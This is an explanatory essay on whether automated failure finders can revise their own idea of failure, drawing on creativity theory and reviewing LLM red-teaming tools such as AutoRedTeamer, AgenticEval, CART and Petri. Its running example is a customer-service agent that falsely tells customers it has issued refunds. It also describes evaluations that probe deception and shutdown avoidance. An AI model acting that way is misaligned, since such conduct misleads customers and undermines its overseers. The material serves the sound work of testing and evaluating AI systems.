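# Exploratory and transformational search in automated testing: can a failure finder revise its own idea of failure?

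## What is the difference between exploring a space of failures and transforming it?

Automated testing uses one program to look for faults in another. In its simplest form, an engineer lists some inputs with the output each should give, and a test program checks the system against the list. A failure finder generates the inputs itself, feeds them to the system under test and reports the ones on which the system fails. Engineers run failure finders on compilers, web browsers, driving software and chatbots. For a chatbot, an input is a message, and a failure may be anything from a rude reply to working instructions for a weapon.

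Every failure finder has an idea of failure that somebody put into the program, perhaps as a fixed rule or as a second model that grades the replies. The program then searches for cases that match. Even an ingenious search may find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought of beforehand. Could a program get past that limit by revising its own idea of failure? The theory of creativity has a vocabulary for this question, because its researchers have long asked how people come up with ideas that their existing way of thinking did not allow.

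### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The terms "exploring" and "transforming" come from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's theory of creativity, which she set out in *The Creative Mind* (1990). In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. The idea need only be new to whoever has it, so someone who reinvents an old proof without having seen it still counts as creative. Boden identifies three ways a person or program can produce a new idea.

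Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Boden's examples include William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump and JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles from a network of more than 30,000 words. In one of its better riddles, a murderer with fibre is a cereal killer.

The other two kinds depend on what Boden calls a conceptual space, the set of ideas that a given set of rules allows. The rules might be those of chess, the sonnet or a theory of molecules. Boden calls them generative rules because following them produces members of the set, much as following English grammar produces English sentences. Often nobody has written the rules down. The spaces differ enormously in size. Boden remarks in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that people have already made every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, but will never run out of limericks.

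Exploratory creativity means moving through such a space to find out what is there. The finds can be surprising, but the rules already permitted them. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, gives the example of Dickens, who described Scrooge with seven adjectives in front of a single noun. Few readers would have guessed that English grammar allows seven, but Dickens did not have to change the grammar to use them. Boden thinks that most of what even great scientists and artists do is exploration.

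Transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's favourite case is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé and the structure of benzene. Kekulé had assumed that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, but a string did not fit the valencies (the number of bonds that each atom can form) in benzene. Rearranging the string would not have solved the problem. By his own account, he dozed off in front of the fire, pictured a snake with its tail in its mouth, and woke with the hunch that benzene might be a ring.

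Boden explains the step from string to ring as the negation of a single property, "open". A string is an open curve, so an atom at its end has a neighbour on only one side. A ring is a closed curve and has no ends. Closing the curve also changes which atoms are neighbours, and Kekulé knew that a molecule's behaviour depends partly on that, so he had good reason to take the picture seriously. His hunch was correct and opened up aromatic chemistry, which other chemists then spent many years exploring in the ordinary way.

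Two ways to transform a space are to negate one of its rules and to drop one. Mathematicians reached non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, and Schoenberg reached atonal music by dropping the convention that a piece has a home key.

"Impossible" here means excluded by a particular set of rules. Boden makes up a sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had ever uttered it before, but English grammar already allowed it. Kekulé's ring was new in a stronger sense, because the rule "molecules are strings" excluded it. Whether an idea is transformational therefore depends on which rules one has in mind, and a claim of transformation means little unless it names them.

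Boden acknowledges that any change of rule, however trivial, allows something the old rules excluded, so on a strict reading every small adjustment would be a transformation. She prefers to count superficial "tweaking" as part of exploration, so somebody has to judge which changes are superficial. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, she adds that the line becomes clearer the better defined the space is. The rules of an automated tester are easier to inspect than those of Impressionism, because one can compare the tester's code, prompts and settings before and after a run.

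### The parts of a failure finder

*A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) formalizes Boden's theory, separating the rules that define a space from the rules for moving through it and the rules for valuing what is found. A failure finder's rules can be divided in a similar way.

A failure finder has an input description, which is the variables or language it uses to represent the inputs it can try. A search rule uses the results so far to pick the next input. Many failure finders also have behaviour descriptors, the features by which they sort what the tested system did, and an archive that stores the results, often as a grid with the descriptors as its axes. The failure test, which software engineers call the oracle, determines whether a given behaviour is a failure. It may be as crude as "the program crashed", or it may be a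 judge model, a language model that scores another system's behaviour against written criteria.

Suppose a shop uses a language model as its customer-service agent, and an engineer sets up a failure finder to probe it. The failure finder writes messages as if from customers, on 6 topics and in 5 tones of voice, and reads the agent's replies. The engineer is worried about insults and leaks of private data, so the failure test covers those two. But the agent sometimes tells customers that it has issued a refund when it has not, and nobody has thought of this fault.

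| Part | In the invented example | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Input description | 6 topics (returns, billing, delivery and so on) and 5 tones (polite, hurried, confused, sarcastic, angry) | The engineer |
| Search rule | Send more messages in the topic and tone pairs where earlier replies scored highest for insult or leakage | The engineer, or the author of a ready-made testing tool |
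| Behaviour descriptors | How polite the reply is, and how many personal details it contains | The engineer |
| Archive | A grid of replies, with politeness along one side and personal details along the other | The engineer fixes the layout, and the program fills it |
| Failure test | A judge model with two questions: does the reply insult the customer, and does it disclose private data? | The engineer, usually from a specification or a company policy |

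People write nearly everything in the right-hand column. The only thing that the program makes for itself is the content of the archive.

### Why more searching does not help

Suppose the failure finder runs 1,000 conversations for each of the 30 pairs of topic and tone, or 30,000 in all. Of these, 5,000 are about returns, and the agent invents a refund in one out of fifty of those. The fault has then occurred 100 times, and the failure finder has stored the full text of each of those conversations.

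The failure finder reports none of the invented refunds. "I have issued your refund, and I am sorry for the trouble" is courteous and contains no private data, so the judge model scores it near zero on both questions, the failure test passes it, and the archive files it in the corner for polite replies with few personal details. With ten times the budget, at the same rate, the failure finder would produce 1,000 invented refunds and the test would pass them all. The failure finder reports a conversation only if it produces that conversation and the test classifies it as a failure. More searching produces more conversations but doesn't change what the test classifies as a failure, so invented refunds would still go unreported.

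A longer search could even make matters slightly worse. The search rule sends more messages wherever earlier scores were high. Calm conversations about returns score low, so the search tests them less and tests, say, angry customers with billing problems more. The failure finder may then encounter the refund fault less often per thousand messages than it did at the start.

An invented refund can reach the reports only by luck, when the same reply also contains an insult. The failure test flags the reply for the insult, and an engineer who reads the conversation may notice the refund too. In that case the engineer, rather than the failure finder, has discovered the new kind of failure.

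Changing the other parts would not make the failure finder catch the invented refunds. A seventh topic or a sixth tone enlarges the input description and may well turn up new insults, but the refunds still pass. A better search rule finds the same two kinds of failure faster. A new behaviour descriptor helps a little more. If the archive also sorted replies by whether the agent claims to have carried out an action, the invented refunds would land in one region of the grid, mixed in with the real ones. Someone browsing the grid might get suspicious, but the failure finder would still not report them as failures.

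Suppose we give the judge model a third question: did the agent claim an action that it did not carry out? To answer it, the judge model also needs the shop's payment records, because a real refund and an invented one look the same in the conversation. With both the question and the records, 100 old conversations that passed yesterday fail today, even though no one has sent the agent a new message.

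Boden's précis includes a case much like the missing records. An early geometry program by Herbert Gelernter produced an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The written proof matched one by the ancient mathematician Pappus, who had imagined lifting the triangle out of the plane and putting it back into its own outline. Gelernter's program represented a triangle as a list of three letters and reached its proof by brute search. However long it searched, it could not have arrived at the idea of lifting a triangle, because it had no way to represent one in space.

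### The odd position of the failure test

All of these changes alter a rule and could loosely be called transformations, but they differ greatly in how fundamental that rule is. Boden holds that the more fundamental the altered constraint, the more surprising the new ideas. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) proposes measuring how fundamental a rule is by drawing a field's rules as a network and counting how many other rules depend on each one. The paper proves that the rule with the highest count is always an axiom. This follows almost directly from how the network is set up, but the counting itself is useful. In the customer-service example, the failure test's scores guide the search, so a new failure test also changes where the search goes, whereas a new tone of voice leaves the failure test unchanged.

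Kekulé's case shows another reason the failure test is peculiar. He changed the rule about what shape a molecule may have but kept the requirement that the valencies fit, and the ring was an improvement because it met that requirement when the string had not. A failure finder that invents a new way to describe inputs, and then finds more insults with it, is making the same kind of change. One that rewrites its failure test is doing something more like changing what counts as a correct structure. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, count a transformation as valuable only if it gives access to new ideas that score well under a fixed evaluation. By that standard, a program cannot get credit for changing the evaluation itself unless something else stays fixed by which to judge the change.

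Programs that transform their own rules have existed for decades. Boden describes some that evolve coloured images by making random changes in their own rules. A person picks the best images in each generation, and the program breeds from those. The new images can look nothing like their parents. Boden thinks it is relatively easy to make the transformations, but hard to state one's aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to do the picking. She also mentions programs in fields with clearer criteria, including one that locates leaks in oil pipelines and others that help to design molecules. Those programs applied the criteria automatically, but people still had to supply them.

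In software testing, a crash is clearly a failure, but the refund example suggests that failures in customer service are harder to define. The engineer wrote down two sensible criteria and missed a third that any customer would have named at once. One can therefore ask which parts of a failure finder the program itself can change, without its engineers, and whether any existing failure finder changes its own failure test.

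## How can one tell exploration from transformation in a given tester?

Boden does not separate the rules that determine what belongs to a space from the rules a person follows to move through it. In a tester, these are different pieces of code, the input description and the search rule, and an engineer can change either without changing the other. Wiggins's framework separates the two kinds of rules and is precise enough to apply to a program part by part.

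### Wiggins's framework

The framework starts with a universe, U, which contains every possible idea in every field, finished or half-finished, including an empty idea from which a search can begin. Wiggins needs U because transformation would be pointless without it. If a conceptual space already contained everything, exploration could reach any idea without any change to the rules.

A set of rules, R, determines which members of U belong to the conceptual space. If R is the rules of harmony in Bach's chorales, the space contains every chorale that follows them, including those Bach never wrote.

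A second set, T (for traversal), describes how a particular creator moves among ideas. T takes the list of ideas being considered and returns a new list, from which the next step starts. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonize a melody in Bach's style at first sight, with a student trying it for the first time. They share R but have very different techniques. The student may be unable to reach some chorales even though no rule of harmony forbids them.

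The last set, E, scores each idea from 0 to 1, and Wiggins counts a score of 0.5 or more as valued. R uses the same scale and cut-off for membership in the space. Membership and value are separate, since a chorale can be correct but dull.

Exploration then means starting from the empty idea, applying T repeatedly, collecting everything it reaches, and keeping whatever scores well under E. T may use R and E along the way, much as a composer might drop a dull phrase early.

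Separating R from T gives two kinds of transformation. An R-transformation changes what belongs to the space, which seems to be what Boden meant by transformation. A T-transformation changes only the way of searching, and may make it possible to find ideas that were already in the space. Wiggins doubts Boden's view that transforming a space is the higher achievement, because a change to R might admit only one unremarkable idea, while a search of the unchanged space might find a superb one that everyone else's technique had missed.

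Ritchie (2012), in *A closer look at creativity as search*, restates the framework more simply. Wiggins writes the rules as strings in a formal language, which interpreters must turn into functions, while Ritchie uses the functions directly. In his version, a system has a set of possibilities, a function that rates how well each one fits the norms of its kind, a function that rates its value, and a search procedure. One of his examples is MCGONAGALL, a poetry generator whose possibilities are texts. The grammar supplies the norms, the value function scores rhythm and closeness to an intended message, and the search procedure is a genetic algorithm. Ritchie also defines what a search can reach in m steps, whereas Wiggins lets it run forever. The m-step version suits testers better because they have limited budgets.

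### The same parts in a tester

In testing, an "idea" is a test case, meaning an input and what the system did in response. For the shop's customer-service agent, it is a whole conversation. R consists of the input description and the behaviour descriptors, because these determine which conversations the failure finder can set up and tell apart. T is the search rule, and E is the failure test.

The choice of what counts as an idea matters more than it may seem. Lahikainen and colleagues tried to fit the framework to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of programs that learn by trial and error. These processes consist of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. The program's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Lahikainen and colleagues list eleven things that could count as an "idea" in this setting and work through three.

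If an idea is a state, the conceptual space is the set of all states. The program cannot alter that set, so it can never transform R. If an idea is instead a step from one state to the next, the space is the set of steps whose probability exceeds some threshold. That probability depends partly on the policy, so ordinary learning, which changes the policy, may add a new step to the space. The same learning therefore changes only T under the first definition but can also change R under the second. Anyone who claims that a tester has transformed its space should define "idea" before looking at the results.

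Lahikainen and colleagues treat the rewards as outside the program's control on all three readings. In a failure finder that learns by trial and error, the reward would normally come from the failure test. Such a program gets better at satisfying E as it learns, but it does not change E.

### When a search comes back empty

Wiggins uses R, T and E to diagnose searches that go wrong. He calls a failure to find anything of value "uninspiration" and distinguishes three causes.

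Hopeless uninspiration means that nothing in the universe has value under E. A failure test with two contradictory requirements would have this effect, because no reply could meet both. A test for leaked card numbers comes close if the agent has no access to card numbers, because such a leak is conceivable but this agent can't produce one. Lahikainen and colleagues point out that Ritchie's restatement leaves it unclear whether "hopeless" refers to everything conceivable or only to the possibilities that a given system works with. The card-number test would be hopeless only under the second reading.

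In conceptual uninspiration, valued ideas exist, but R excludes all of them. For example, the agent might insult customers only when they write in Welsh, while the input description covers only English. More searching will not help, so somebody has to change R or E.

Generative uninspiration means that the space contains valued ideas but T does not reach them. For example, the agent might be rude to confused customers with delivery problems, but the search rule stopped testing that pair of topic and tone after a few low scores. Wiggins considers this the least serious case, since the usual remedy is to change T. But he admits that a useful change requires an example of what T is missing, and he sees no clear way to get one except by picking at random, searching the whole space or asking a person.

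All of these problems produce the same empty report. The report may also be empty because the system under test has none of the faults the tester is looking for. Wiggins calls a creative system "ill-formed" if its universe or its space contains nothing of value, but a tester in that position may be testing a well-behaved agent.

The opposite problem is "aberration", in which T leads outside the space that R defines. This happens easily when a language model writes the test messages. A model instructed to use only six topics and five tones may still produce a customer who complains in rhyming couplets. Suppose 12 messages in a run fall outside this grid. If the failure test flags all 12 of the resulting conversations, Wiggins calls the aberration perfect and recommends widening R to include them. If it flags only some, the aberration is productive. R should then expand just far enough to include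 the flagged cases, and the others can serve as examples of what T should avoid. If it flags none, the aberration is pointless, and T needs correcting to stop producing such messages.

This advice is sensible as long as E is sound. But suppose one of the 12 stray messages mentions an order from last year, and the agent responds by inventing a refund. The shop's failure test checks only for insults and private data, so it passes the conversation. If it passes the other 11 too, the aberration counts as pointless, and an engineer who follows Wiggins's advice will train the search rule to stop writing messages like these, even though one of them exposed a fault. Each of the six diagnoses takes E as given, so none can reveal that E is missing something.

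### The refund example in numbers

A small run shows the effect of changing each part. Suppose the shop's failure finder holds 600 conversations, 200 of them about returns. As before, the agent invents a refund in one returns conversation out of fifty, so the run contains 4 invented refunds. The failure finder reports none of them.

The engineer first changes T, the search rule, to devote half the budget to returns. Of the next 600 conversations, 300 are about returns, and 6 of those contain an invented refund. The failure finder again reports none.

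Next, the engineer restores the old search rule and changes R. Until now, every test account had a recent order, because nobody had thought to vary this. The new input description includes the state of the account, and half of the 200 returns conversations now involve an order too old for a refund. When the customer insists, the agent falsely claims to have issued a refund in 38 of these 100 conversations, compared with 2 of the 100 with recent orders. That makes 40 invented refunds in 600 conversations, ten times as many as in the original run, and the tester still reports none of them.

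Finally, the engineer changes E by giving the judge model the payment records and the third question, about actions that the agent claimed but did not carry out. The engineer then re-scores the stored conversations without running new ones. If the new failure test makes no mistakes, the results are as follows.

| Run of 600 conversations | Invented refunds | Reported by the old failure test | Reported by the new failure test |
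|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| New search rule (T) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| New input description (R) | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The change to R was still worth making. With only the new failure test, the engineer would have 4 scattered reports and might dismiss them as flukes. Adding the account states raises the total to 40, and 38 of those involve orders that were too old, which points to the cause.

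In the next run, the failure finder will probably send more messages about old orders, because those conversations now score highly, but its search rule hasn't changed. In Ritchie's version, the search procedure takes the norms and the value function as inputs, so a new value function redirects the search without changing the procedure. A change in behaviour may come from any of the rules, so one has to compare the rules themselves to find out which one changed.

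### Who judges a change of rules?

So far the engineer has made all the changes. To make them itself, a program would have to search through possible rules, and Wiggins describes what that would involve. Rules are strings of symbols, so the set of all possible rules is also a universe that can be searched, and transforming a rule amounts to exploring that universe. This search needs the same three parts as any other. A meta-level R decides which strings are well-formed rules, a meta-level T proposes new ones, and a meta-level E judges them.

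Wiggins adds that the creator must be "in some sense aware" of its own rules, because otherwise it could not search for alternatives to them. He would class a lucky accident as serendipity. For a program, awareness could mean only that it can read its rules and has a procedure for editing them. A language model can read and rewrite a rubric in plain English if the engineer has given it access to the file.

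The meta-level E is the difficult part. Wiggins's minimal proposal requires a transformation to produce at least one new idea that is valuable under the existing E. In the shop, the old failure test passed every invented refund, so the account states get no credit for them, even though they multiplied the number of invented refunds by ten. They would get credit only if they also turned up a new insult or leak. Without that, a program that kept only credited changes would discard them.

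The proposal gives no guidance on changing E itself. Wiggins notes that discovering new ideas may change how people evaluate them, and leaves the question to future work. It is hard to see how E alone could determine whether such a change is an improvement. The old failure test would classify all 40 reports of invented refunds as false alarms. If the new failure test is scored by how many failures it reports, a test that flags every conversation will report 600 out of 600 and get the highest score.

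Ritchie's meta-level search ranges over whole systems, including their value functions, so a program could in principle revise its idea of value. (Ritchie would call this a "revision" and reserves "transformation" for cases in which the norms change.) A separate meta-level function rates the candidate systems. Ritchie suggests that it could use statistics such as the share of a system's untypical products that are of high quality, calculated from the system's own ratings or from independent ones, such as human judgments. He thinks that independent ratings are the right way to assess how well a system performs, but that only its own ratings make sense inside the system.

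That may be acceptable for a poetry generator, but with a revised failure test, the system's own ratings are in dispute. The revision would need a standard that stays fixed while the test changes, and neither Wiggins nor Ritchie supplies one.

*Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) follows the same arrangement in turning Boden's three kinds of creativity into procedures for a language model. It divides the rules of a problem into task requirements, which the model must meet, and working assumptions, which the model may change. The transformational procedure proposes new assumptions and keeps only those that preserve the original task and open up a different region of solutions.

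They generated ten solutions per method on each of three design tasks. With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best on two of them, managing traffic on a one-lane bridge and setting an electricity tariff. With the smaller model Qwen3-14B, on 100 tasks that asked for scientific hypotheses, the exploratory procedure did best, winning 32.7% of pairwise comparisons against 25.5% for the next-best method. Ten solutions is a small sample, and both models are old by now, but the results fit Wiggins's doubt that transforming is always better. PhD students and judge models scored the design solutions, and a judge model compared the hypotheses. The procedures could not change what those judges counted as good.

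### Objections to the distinction

Transformation may not need its own name if it is just exploration one level up, an idea Wiggins traces to an informal conjecture by Alan Bundy. Thornton (2010), in the lecture notes *Generative Creativity*, raises a similar doubt, observing that one can view transformation as a search through a space of conceptual spaces. Johnson, in *Search and notions of creativity*, extends the argument to everything people make. All of it lies within the space of physically possible actions, so one could say that people only explore that space and never transform anything.

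The objection is mathematically correct, but a program can explore only spaces it has a procedure for searching. Johnson cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that what is impossible in fact is sometimes more interesting than what is possible in principle. The shop's failure finder has a procedure for choosing messages but none for editing its failure test. The test is one point in a vast space of possible tests, but that doesn't help the program find the refunds.

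Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, also reply to Wiggins on this point. They expect a search over ways of organizing a space to be much slower than a search within it, and to have a different objective. The different objective matters more for failure tests, because a search over them needs some way to tell a good test from a bad one, which an ordinary search for failures does not need.

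Ritchie (2006) made a more damaging complaint in *The transformational creativity hypothesis*. He examined the claim that the highest form of creativity comes from transforming a conceptual space, and concluded that "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague for anyone to test the claim. He added that this vagueness need not stop people from writing creative programs.

The formal versions of Boden's theory only partly answer him, because they disagree with one another. Wiggins treats Kekulé's ring as a change to R. Luke and Cronin's model has no rules of membership. Instead, a space has a "topology", which gives the probability of discovering each new idea given the ones already found. On this account, Kekulé was unlikely to see the benzene ring because it was so unusual, and no rule excluded it. The most famous example of transformation is therefore a change to R in one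 model and something more like a change to T in the other.

The two models agree more closely on evaluation. Wiggins keeps it separate from both R and T. Luke and Cronin say that changing the value function is different from changing the topology, because it concerns ideas one had rejected rather than ideas one had failed to notice. The invented refunds fit this description well, since the failure finder already had them in its records and had marked them as passes.

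*Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso, 2024) gives a checkable definition of transformation. In its example, a record-shop assistant tries to work out what a customer means by "grey music" from the songs she names. After each song, the assistant forms a hypothesis, effectively a program that decides which songs belong to the genre. A song is transformative if the hypothesis after hearing it differs from the one before. Telling transformation from well-prepared exploration therefore requires a fixed starting point, which provides an earlier hypothesis for comparison.

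They also prove two results that apply to testers. A new song need not change the hypothesis, since the assistant may not learn from what it hears. A song the assistant has already heard can change the hypothesis, unless the hypothesis depends only on which songs have come up and not on their order or repetition. So unfamiliar conversations in a tester's log are not evidence that it has revised its concept of failure, and it may have revised that concept without seeing anything new.

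Under this definition, a learner's hypothesis can change without affecting how it sorts songs. For example, the learner might add a comment to its hypothesis after every song, recording how confident it is, yet sort songs exactly as before. A failure finder built on a language model could similarly reword its rubric every night without changing its verdicts. To detect this, one can keep a copy of the original failure test and a set of old cases, run the original and current tests on those cases, and compare the verdicts.

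The difference between exploration and transformation might still be one of degree. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) takes this view. Its system designs spaceships for computer games, and between rounds it relearns how to measure the difference between ships. It never relaxes a constraint, and every ship from the later rounds was possible at the start, though very unlikely. The paper compares the change to a painter taking up a new technique. Johnson similarly asks whether building up a vocabulary of parts within a huge space might be more transformational than a routine change to a trivial space.

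The refund numbers partly support them for search rules and descriptions. Going from 4 invented refunds to 6 is only a difference in frequency. The original rules would also produce about 40 invented refunds in 6,000 conversations, but none would involve an order that was too old, because the failure finder had no way to set one up. The reports are different because, with a consistent judge model, the number of invented refunds reported because no real refund was made stays at zero, whatever the budget, until somebody changes E.

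Changes to E also vary in size. Lowering the cut-off score from 0.5 to 0.45 might flip 3 verdicts out of 600, while adding the question about unperformed actions flips 40 in the run with account states. The number of flipped verdicts roughly measures how large a change is, but it does not measure whether the change is an improvement.

The distinction between exploration and transformation still applies to a tester that writes plain language, even though English can express any message a customer might type. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^80 possible strings of twenty words, and a run of 600 conversations tries a negligible fraction of them. Ritchie's measure of what a search can reach in m steps is therefore more informative than a list of what the language permits. A tester can also reach a case without counting it as a failure. The tester in the original run reached 4 invented refunds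 in ordinary English and reported none of them. Some inputs here also can't be expressed in English at all, such as the age of an order, which no message can change.

### Four things a tester can change

The distinction between R and T is somewhat blurred and depends on the choice of model. E is easier to distinguish from both. Revising E also requires a standard for judging failure tests, which Wiggins's three sets of rules don't include. These distinctions give four grades of change.

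| What the tester changes | Example from the shop | Do verdicts on old conversations change? |
|---|---|---|
| Its search rule | Half the budget goes to returns | No |
| Its descriptions of inputs or behaviour | The age of the order becomes a variable | No |
| Its failure test | The judge model also asks about actions that the agent claimed but did not carry out | Yes, for some of them |
| The standard by which failure tests are judged | "Matches the shop's written policy" becomes "predicts which customers will complain" | Only once somebody uses the new standard to choose a new failure test |

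The last column is a useful check on how designers label a change. Adding a behaviour descriptor may move old conversations to different squares of the archive, but it should not change their verdicts. If a supposed change of description does change verdicts, it has also changed the failure test.

The fourth grade is the most powerful and the hardest to trust, because a tester that can rewrite the standard can make any failure test look like an improvement. For instance, it could rank failure tests by how often they agree with its own past verdicts, and the invented refunds would pass again.

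Telling the two apart also requires knowing who wrote the new rule. In the refund example, the engineer wrote all three changes to the failure finder's rules, so the program itself transformed nothing. Other cases fall in between. A program might choose a new search rule from a menu that an engineer prepared, and so select a rule without writing one. Or a language model might draft a new question for the judge model and an engineer might approve it. Both then contributed to the change, and how much the program contributed depends partly on how many bad drafts the engineer rejected.

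## What do today's failure finders hold fixed?

In each of the methods below, people supply the idea of failure, and the program does not revise it during the run. Papers on automated testing often describe their methods as "adaptive", "lifelong" or "self-evolving", and nearly all of these methods change something as they run. The methods below differ in how much they change besides the idea of failure.

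A program changes a search rule when, for example, it writes a new method of attack or trains a new policy for picking inputs. New results alone do not change the rule, as in the shop example. The distinction is not always clear, but it separates some methods that look alike.

### Crashes and collisions

A coverage-guided fuzzer tests a program by feeding it odd or damaged inputs. To test an image viewer, an engineer might supply a few ordinary pictures. The fuzzer flips bits, deletes chunks and splices files together, then runs the viewer on each result and records which parts of the viewer's code ran. If a file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

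The collection of files grows throughout the run and may eventually look nothing like the original pictures. But the fuzzer keeps making the same kinds of change and recording which code ran in the same way. It reports a failure only if the viewer crashes, hangs or triggers a memory checker. A viewer that displayed every picture upside down would pass. Engineers can catch such faults by adding an assertion, a condition that the program must satisfy at a given point, but they have to think of the condition first.

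Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses simulations to look for failures. The tester controls the disturbances in a simulated encounter, such as how the pilots respond. The engineers define the failure event in advance, typically as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The tester gets a reward for causing this event and a penalty for using unlikely disturbances, so it learns to find the most likely ways a near-collision could happen. If the event doesn't occur, the tester gets another penalty, which grows with the distance between the aircraft.

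Training a policy for choosing disturbances changes the tester's search rule but not the event it searches for. Suppose the avoidance system keeps two aircraft far apart by ordering a needless and violent dive. The tester counts this as a wide miss and moves away from such encounters, much as the shop's failure finder moved away from calm conversations about returns.

### Grids and growing libraries of attacks

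Chatbots seldom crash when they misbehave, so their testers usually rely on judge models to detect failures. Researchers call this testing red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, stores its attacks in a grid with risk categories along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another square, and the new prompt replaces the one already there if a judge model rates it as more effective. The search fills the grid with stronger prompts, but the risk categories and attack styles stay fixed.

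*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting the program add new attack methods. One part of the system searches the past year's research papers for attacks, scores each paper for novelty and likely effectiveness, and implements the promising attacks in Python. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. A memory records how well each attack works, alone and in combination with others, and a language model uses these records to choose attacks for each test case.

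The larger library seems to help. On HarmBench, a standard benchmark of harmful requests, AutoRedTeamer succeeded in 82% of cases against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for the next-best method. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded in 28% of cases, compared with 14% for the next-best method. Both target models are now old, so these results are weak evidence of how well the system would do against current ones.

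AutoRedTeamer also writes some of its own input descriptions. Given a category such as hate speech, it lists components, such as coded language, and settings where they might appear, such as social media or academic writing. But the user supplies the category. For their test of coverage, Zhou and colleagues took 314 categories from the AIR taxonomy, an existing classification of AI risks. A judge model labels each response as harmful or not, and the system tries to maximize the share labeled harmful.

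The same criterion for success determines which new attacks enter the library. The program tries each attack on a sample of HarmBench and revises the attack's code if it succeeds less than 30% of the time. This is close to Wiggins's minimal proposal, in which a change of rules is credited for producing something that the existing evaluation rates highly. An attack that reliably exposed a fault the judge doesn't count as harm would score zero, and the program would try to fix the attack.

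### Closed loops

*AgenticEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that comes closer to writing its own failure test. A language model reads a regulation, breaks it into small rules and searches the web for examples of content that would comply with or violate each rule. A second model writes test questions for each rule and a criterion for judging each answer. An evaluator model marks the answers. An analyst model then studies the passes and failures and writes a new attack strategy, which the second model uses in the next round.

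Over three rounds, GPT-5's pass rate on questions about the EU AI Act fell from 72.5% to 36.4%. GPT-5 did not change between rounds, so the drop came from harder questions. Without the analyst, the final pass rate was 48.6%, which suggests that learning from earlier answers made the questions much harder.

Here people wrote neither the questions nor the criteria, but they did write the documents that the criteria came from: the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards body NIST, and the Singapore financial regulator's principles for AI. The published results divide these into 19 categories, including social scoring, privacy violations and fairness. Each new question gets a new criterion, but the verdicts on old answers don't change. The system therefore extends its failure test to new cases without revising what counts as a failure.

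If the document contained a rule against false statements to customers, AgenticEval might well write a question that exposed the invented refunds of the shop's customer-service agent. If the document had no such rule, the later rounds wouldn't add one.

The system could also misread a regulation, and Wang and colleagues describe its output as a technical interpretation with no legal authority. The evaluator's verdicts matched human annotations on 88% to 91% of the 100 cases they checked per document. This agreement is decent evidence for the individual verdicts, but it does not test whether the criteria omit something important.

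*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a newer closed-loop tester, takes its categories directly from its settings. It divides the work among the target, a judge model and a "Challenger" that writes the tests. After each test, the program updates the average risk score for that test's category. It mostly uses these results to choose the next category through Thompson sampling, which favours categories that look likely to produce failures but still sometimes tries uncertain ones.

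Before the run, the user sets the lists of risk categories, capabilities and attack strategies, the judge's rubric, and the weights that combine severity, likely extent of harm, reproducibility and the judge's confidence into a single risk score. These can differ between deployments, but the program does not change them during a run. A listed category has an average of zero until the initial survey reaches it, but a category missing from the list has no average, so the program can never choose it.

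CART found more failures than a replay of fixed prompts on every target where Zhang and colleagues compared the two. They warn that these results do not estimate how often the targets fail in real use, because CART deliberately concentrates on weak spots. They also found that different pairings of Challenger and judge model led the search to different evidence, as one would expect, because the judge's verdicts guide which tests come next.

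### Petri's seeds and its judge

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for testing how language models behave in long simulated conversations. Researchers write "seed instructions", which briefly describe a scenario for one model, the auditor, to try on the model being tested. One tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows. Another has it pose as a wealth-management firm and leave a file revealing that the tested model will soon be told to recommend riskier investments.

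The auditor plays the users and invents the software tools and documents that the target sees. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down. The first release included 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic tried on 14 models.

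The auditor can improvise a great deal within a conversation, but people provide the seeds and the dimensions. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying scenarios that people had written. Much stronger models have come out since, so this may no longer be true.

People widen Petri's search by writing new scenarios, or seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, bringing the total to 181. Petri's developers say they brainstorm possible behaviours, drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They then draft instructions, try them on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts. They also invite outsiders to contribute seeds, because a larger library is more likely to uncover failures that nobody has seen before.

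Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic passed development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic listed the main changes as a more flexible architecture, more realistic test settings and a link to Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. The list includes no new scenarios. *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, gives the number of built-in seeds as "over 170".

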